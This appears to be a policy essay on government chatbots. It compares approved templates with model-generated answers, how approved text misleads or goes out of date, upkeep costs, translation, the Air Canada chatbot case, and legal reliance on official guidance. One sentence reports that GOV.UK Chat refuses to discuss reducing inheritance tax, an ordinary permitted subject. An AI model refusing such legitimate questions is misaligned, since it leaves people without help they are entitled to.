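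Better models weaken the case for using templates everywhere. They make it sensible to generate answers to ordinary questions, where an incomplete answer does little harm and the guidance covers far more than officials could rewrite as templates. The case for templates remains strong where omitting one condition can lead someone to lose thousands of pounds or their right to stay in the country.

### Fixed text for high-stakes subjects

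Chat's router already provides most of what a mixed service needs. GDS could add a response strategy for about 100 high-stakes subjects and have the software display approved text whenever the model selected one of them. All other questions would go to the generator, as they do now. Inheritance tax would be a good candidate. Chat currently refuses to discuss how to reduce it, and an approved summary of the main exemptions would be more useful.

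A mixed design would still give some wrong answers because the router can make mistakes. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 questions are high-stakes, and the generator would get 10% of those, or 20, wrong. With a mixed design, the router might send 190 of the 200 to approved text and miss ten. If 3% of the 190 people received the wrong text, that would be about six wrong answers, and the generator would add about one more from the ten missed questions. The total would fall from 20 to about seven, and officials could reduce it further by correcting the texts that caused problems.

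The service also needs a rule for high-stakes questions that no approved text fits. These should go to staff rather than back to the generator, because mistakes are most likely in unusual cases. Chat can't yet refer questions to staff, and a mixed service without staff can only show a phone number.

Follow-up questions could undo the benefit. The father might receive an approved text on childcare and then ask, "What if I also get a bonus?" Chat uses earlier messages as context, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), so the generator could restate the rule in its own words and omit the limit. To prevent this, developers would have to make Chat use approved text for the rest of the conversation or refer the father to a person.

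For some subjects, a single approved sentence may be enough. Whenever Chat retrieved a passage about Tax-Free Childcare, ordinary software could add "Each parent must earn no more than £100,000 a year" in a marked box above the generated answer. The model could still write that there is no limit, but the final check could look for that contradiction before the answer reached the father, and he would see it himself if the check missed it.

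Someone would also have to keep the approved text consistent with the guidance. If the limit changed, the generator might use the new figure while the box still showed the old one. GOV.UK's publishing system already notifies Chat's index when a page changes, so it could also alert the official responsible for each approved text based on that page. The service could then withdraw the text until that official had checked it.

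## How can an approved answer still mislead?

Even the right template can mislead people if officials simplified the rule too much or if the rule has changed since they approved the text. A better model won't fix either problem, because the model doesn't write the text.

### Simple answers about complicated law

Blank and Osofsky (2023), two US law professors, use the word "simplexity" in *Automated Agencies* for official explanations that make complicated law look simple without making clear that it is still complicated. They found many examples in the tools that federal agencies use to answer questions from the public. None of the agencies whose officials they interviewed let AI compose its answers. Officials had vetted every answer, as in a template service.

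One of these tools, the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), asks a taxpayer a series of fixed questions and then displays an answer. Blank and Osofsky imagine parents whose daughter has won a university swimming scholarship. Her offer letter requires her to stay eligible for swim meets, including by meeting fitness and health requirements. She may also have to join fundraising events. The parents want to know whether the scholarship is taxable.

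Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship isn't taxable if the university would let the student keep it even when they couldn't take part, for example because of an injury. The tool asks how much of the scholarship was payment for services the student had to perform, but not whether the university would cancel it in that case. The parents think of the swim meets and the fundraising, choose "All", and the tool tells them the scholarship is taxable.

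That answer may be wrong. The fitness requirement in the letter leaves it unclear whether the university would keep paying if their daughter got hurt. If it would, the family loses money by following the tool. If the mistake added $1,500 a year to their tax, they would overpay by $6,000 over four years, and the IRS would have little reason to look for an error in its own favour.

Agencies have good reasons to keep answers short. One official told Blank and Osofsky that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content", and another said user tests had confirmed this. A short answer may also be better than the alternatives. Some IRS publications run to hundreds of pages, and in 2021 IRS staff answered only 11% of the phone calls they received. The IRS built the first version of the tool for its own phone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers, and concluded that it made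 the staff faster and more accurate.

But the scholarship answer could have stayed short and still covered injuries with one extra sentence: "This may not apply if the university would keep paying when you can't compete."

Blank and Osofsky did the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends ways to improve how other agencies work. They held ten interviews in 2021, almost all with people at agencies that already had well-developed tools, and didn't interview users. They chose the examples themselves. The study is therefore good evidence of how approved answers can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

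ACUS turned the study into 20 recommendations in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). It advises agencies to be open about the limits of an answer when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and to link to the law itself where feasible. It also asks agencies whose tools give programmed responses to publish all the questions and answers. A template service could easily do this, and charities and professional advisers could then check the library for mistakes before many people had relied on the answers.

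### Circumstances the text doesn't mention

Emma, the chatbot of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, resembles the UK's consular service more closely. People type questions in their own words, and Emma matches each question to text officials have approved. Blank and Osofsky asked it, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Emma replied that trips of less than a year don't usually affect permanent residence, though people who no longer intend to make the US their home can lose it.

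This is a reasonable answer about permanent residence. But many permanent residents plan to become citizens, which normally requires five years of continuous residence. An absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless the applicant can convince officials that it didn't. A woman who spent eight months abroad caring for a sick relative could keep her right to live in the US but still have to wait longer for citizenship.

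Emma offered links to more information, but to find the warning, the user would have had to choose a link about physical presence and then read the page that opened beneath the chat. The warning was also on another page, in a tab labelled for trips of more than a year, which she had no reason to open. A lawyer would probably have asked whether she hoped to become a citizen.

Testers who only check whether the service chose the right template would count Emma's reply as a success. To find this kind of failure, they have to ask what a reader might do after reading it and what could then go wrong. They could also ask an immigration adviser which follow-up questions clients usually need to be asked.

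Officials can't include every possible warning, because the template would be too long to read. They have to judge how many readers each omission affects and how badly. A template that misleads 3% of the 5,000 people who receive it each year misleads 150 people. A warning that could prevent a delay in their citizenship should go in the first paragraph, while one that could only save them a second trip to the post office can probably stay on the linked page.

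### Templates that go out of date

A single change can make many templates wrong. When the fee for an emergency travel document rises, for example, the old fee may still appear in the templates on lost passports, stolen passports and children travelling alone. If 12 templates mention the fee and each exists in five languages, officials have 60 texts to correct. Storing the fee once, in a table that fills a blank in all 60, would avoid most of this work, but it wouldn't help when a new condition changes the meaning of a whole paragraph.

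Someone also has to notice when the law changes. Blank and Osofsky couldn't always tell who in an agency was responsible for noticing, because officials mentioned policy teams, content teams, lawyers, working groups and others. In some agencies, a central team wrote the text and sent each update to the website, the chatbot and sometimes the call centre. In another arrangement, the chatbot team wrote separate text and had to monitor legal changes on its own. The first arrangement seems safer for a template service because one correction can reach every channel.

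New laws are easier to handle because an agency usually knows when one takes effect. One official said it was harder when guidance "maybe gets outdated" without a change in the law. For example, an embassy might move its appointments online, or a local registry might start asking for a different certificate, in which case anyone who follows the old template will bring the wrong papers.

Approved advice can quickly become dangerous in a crisis. A template that tells travellers to go to the airport and ask their airline about the next flight is sensible after a cancellation, but it could get someone killed if fighting breaks out around the airport that evening. The Western Australian Government's guidance for agencies, *Government Public Facing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots (Large Language Models)*, rates a chatbot about a new disease outbreak as high risk, partly because of the information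 it would give the public.

During the pandemic, the Interactive Tax Assistant could tell people that the 2020 filing deadline had moved to 15 July, but Emma's text on travel still implied that an absence of more than a year could threaten permanent residence. That was the general rule, but a border official told a reporter that officers were taking cancelled flights into account, case by case. Some people stuck abroad may not have tried to return because the text didn't mention this. Promising leniency would also have been wrong, since an officer could refuse it. The text could have said that officers were considering each case and told people whom to contact.

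Regular reviews help less than they might appear to. Let λ be the average number of times a year that the rule behind a template changes, and T the number of years between reviews. If changes come at random and officials notice them only at a review, the share of templates that are out of date on an average day is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Suppose a service has 300 templates and each underlying rule changes once every two years on average. With yearly reviews, about 64 of the 300 will be out of date on an average day. Reviews every three months reduce this to about 18. If every rule change triggers an alert to the right official, who corrects the text within two days, the number falls to about one. Reviews are still necessary for changes that trigger no alert, such as the registry's new certificate.

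### What to record for each template

To make alerts and corrections work, a service needs a record for each template. An invented one might look like this:

| Item | Entry for template T14 |
|---|---|
| Title | Get an emergency travel document |
| Owner | A named official in the passport team, and a deputy |
| Source | The fee regulations and the GOV.UK page on these documents |
| Current version | Version 7, in use since 3 March |
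| Expiry date | 3 September |
| Linked texts | Polish and Welsh translations, and two other templates that give the same fee |
| If withdrawn | Refer the question to staff |

Each template's owner should be one person, because members of a team can each assume that somebody else is checking it. A deputy covers holidays and resignations. A link to the template's source lets software find every affected template when a rule changes, and the linked texts show what else to correct.

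An expiry date forces someone to review the template, but if 100 templates expire on the same night, staff will receive all the questions those templates used to answer. Officials can spread the dates over the year and send reminders a month ahead. They could also keep using a template on lost luggage for a few days after it expires, but they should stop using one on child custody at once.

If developers withdraw T14 by deleting it, the model no longer has the right option and may choose "Renew a passport from abroad" instead. It is safer to leave T14 on the model's list and have the software refer the question to staff, or show an emergency notice with a phone number, when the model selects it. Someone on duty at night and at weekends needs the authority to make this change without waiting for the template's owner.

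After an agency changes an answer, someone who received the earlier version may need to prove what it contained. None of the agencies Blank and Osofsky studied gave the public an archive of past answers. ACUS recommends a searchable public archive that explains each change, and a written record of the conversation with the date and time. For a template service, the record could be a short email containing the text and its version number.

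### How much does upkeep cost?

Agencies rarely publish upkeep costs separately. The reported C$18 million for Canada's chatbot Charlie, for example, doesn't show how much was spent on keeping its answers accurate. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that it was hard to find enough resources to maintain their tools. Writing separate text for a tool was also slow and laborious, partly because a team had to create it from scratch.

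As a rough estimate, if the service with 300 templates reviews each one four times a year, and each review takes the owner and a second official half an hour each, reviews would take 1,200 hours a year. If the rules behind the templates change 150 times a year and each correction takes three hours, corrections would add 450 hours. The total is about 1,650 hours, or roughly one full-time job.

That is little work for a service that handles 100,000 written enquiries a year, but the work grows with the number of texts. At the same rate, the more than 10,000 question-answer pairs in the COVID-19 chatbot Jennifer would need more than 30 full-time staff. A public body that keeps adding templates to improve its coverage therefore has to add staff too, or the extra templates will gradually become a source of wrong answers.

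### Translation and access

Translation can make an accurate template misleading. In UK immigration law, "leave to remain" means permission to stay, but a word-for-word translation may refer to departing or make no sense. "You may apply" can mean that a person has permission to apply or that they might do so, and many languages use different words for the two meanings.

The translator should understand both the rule and the two languages. A second person can translate the text back into English without seeing the original, which will expose some changes of meaning. Keeping a document's official English name next to the translation also helps, because the reader will see that name on the form.

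A public body can't fully control the wording people read. If it offers only English, some people will use their browser's translation tool, and no official will see the result. For an important subject, a checked translation is safer, even if it takes longer to update. If the English text changes before the translation does, the service should withdraw the translation until someone has checked it.

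People who write in other languages may also get fewer answers. US Citizenship and Immigration Services reported in 2020 that Emma had a success rate of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish, so failures were about 40% more common in Spanish. These rates may overstate how often Emma was right, because the agency pointed to a fall in "I don't know" replies, and a chatbot that replies more often isn't necessarily right more often. Emma could also read its answers aloud, but only in English.

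Some people may be unable to describe their problem in writing because they have had a stroke, never learned to write well, or are too frightened to explain what has happened. A woman whose husband has taken her passport may type only, "How do I get a new passport?" The template on replacing a passport correctly matches her words, but she may need help to leave him safely. Officials could add a line near the top of that template saying, "If someone is keeping your passport from you, call us." She would then see the offer of help even though the service can't detect her situation.

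There is little evidence on who has trouble with these services. New York's auditors found that small changes in wording confused the MyCity chatbot and worried about how this would affect people with learning disabilities, but they didn't measure the effect. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies study how their users differ in characteristics such as income, education and disability. They are especially concerned about people who can't afford a lawyer. These people will probably treat a short answer as the law, whereas richer people can pay someone to find the exception it leaves out.

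ACUS recommends a route to a human representative when a tool doesn't answer the question or is hard to use. WA Government guidance also advises agencies to let people avoid the AI system. Both options depend on having enough staff. When the IRS was answering 11% of its calls, some taxpayers paid companies to keep redialling for them, which made it even harder for everyone else to get through.

### The Air Canada case

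The best-known case about who bears the loss when a chatbot is wrong is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. According to the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot's reply linked to, passengers couldn't apply after travelling.

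To win, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another.

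Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada's chatbot probably didn't make up its answer, although many people took the case to be about AI doing that. An Air Canada spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, also suggests that the chatbot may have sent scripted replies. If so, Air Canada lost because a stored answer contradicted its own policy, and an approved template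 could do the same.

The Air Canada decision is weak as a precedent. In another case, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described the tribunal's earlier decisions as persuasive but "not binding". The tribunal mostly handles small claims of up to C$5,000. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms that it didn't produce, and it gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

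The case is even less useful against a government. The airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with its customer, and someone asking an embassy for help has no such relationship. The tribunal also can't resolve claims against a provincial or federal government, according to *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*, the Government of British Columbia's official summary of the tribunal's powers. The New York commissioner who said this "can't happen to government" had a point about liability, because a public body is less likely to have to pay.

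### Can people rely on official guidance?

US law gives people little protection when an approved answer misleads them. Blank and Osofsky explain that the Interactive Tax Assistant's statements don't bind the IRS, because informal guidance can't change the meaning of a statute. Taxpayers can rely on what the IRS publishes in its Internal Revenue Bulletin, but the tool's answers don't appear there.

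Blank and Osofsky's main example is a car salesman who asks whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. The tool says yes, although the IRS has fought such claims in court and won some. (Most employees haven't been able to deduct these costs since 2018, so the example now fits a self-employed person better.) If the IRS rejects his claim, he owes the tax. He may also owe a penalty, because one common defence requires a source from an official list, and the tool isn't on it. Cauble's *Exceptional Cases* (2025) discusses a similar example from Blank and Osofsky's later book, about a recent graduate in a new job, and agrees that people misled by informal guidance have few legal options.

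The US Supreme Court decided a similar question in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, who received a federal disability pension, asked the Navy, his former employer, how much he could earn without losing it. An employee there gave him incorrect advice and an official document that had been accurate when issued but was now out of date. Richmond relied on both, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Court ruled that he couldn't recover the money, because wrong advice from an official can't authorise a payment that Congress hasn't allowed.

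UK law is somewhat more generous, because a court can hold a public body to what it has said if someone has a "legitimate expectation" that it will keep its word. In a leading tax case, *ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), the court required a statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". It also expected taxpayers who wanted a ruling on their own affairs to disclose all the relevant facts.

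A template may fail this test because it is general. It goes to people whose circumstances the public body doesn't know, and it often contains words such as "usually", which make it more accurate but harder to enforce. Even someone with a good case would need to go to court, which could cost far more than a missed flight.

A person in the UK can also sue for a careless statement, but has to show that the public body took on a responsibility to them for the statement's accuracy. That will probably be difficult when the same text goes to thousands of people. The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints about government departments for free. The Ombudsman can recommend compensation, but can't order a department to pay it.

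### Does approved text remove the user's risk?

The consular service's supplier claims 100% accuracy because the answers reflect approved policy. An American official made much the same argument to Blank and Osofsky, saying that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". That official's agency therefore checked only whether its tool had matched the question to the right answer. If an agency treats approval as proof of accuracy, its tests can't reveal mistakes in the approved text.

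Approval removes the risk that a model will invent a rule, but an approved text can still cost users money if it is outdated or incomplete. Suppose Sarah, the invented traveller in Lisbon, receives the right template, but it says emergency travel documents take one day when they now take three. She misses her flight and pays £300 for another. The supplier can correctly say that its software sent the approved words, and the department can point to a warning on the page. Sarah bears the loss unless one of them chooses to compensate her.

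Her complaint should at least be easy to prove if the department kept a record of the version it sent her. Moffatt had to rely on a screenshot of the chatbot's reply.

A public body could take on some of the risk itself. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies let people rely on a tool's statements when these don't depend on the user's answers. This fits approved templates fairly well, because everyone who receives a template gets the same text. For all automated guidance, they would also let people use a reasonable mistake as a defence against penalties. ACUS was more cautious, asking agencies only to consider such a defence and to announce their position clearly.

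A consular service might be able to afford a promise to compensate people for its own mistakes. Suppose it sends 100,000 templates a year, 0.5% of them contain a wrong statement, and one in ten of the people affected loses £300. Compensation would cost £15,000 a year, less than the salary of the person who keeps the templates up to date. The cost would be much higher for tax or benefits, where one outdated sentence could affect thousands of people for years. In the US, an agency might also need permission from Congress to pay. Waiving penalties would be a more realistic first step, since the person would still owe the correct tax but wouldn't be fined for relying on the government's answer.
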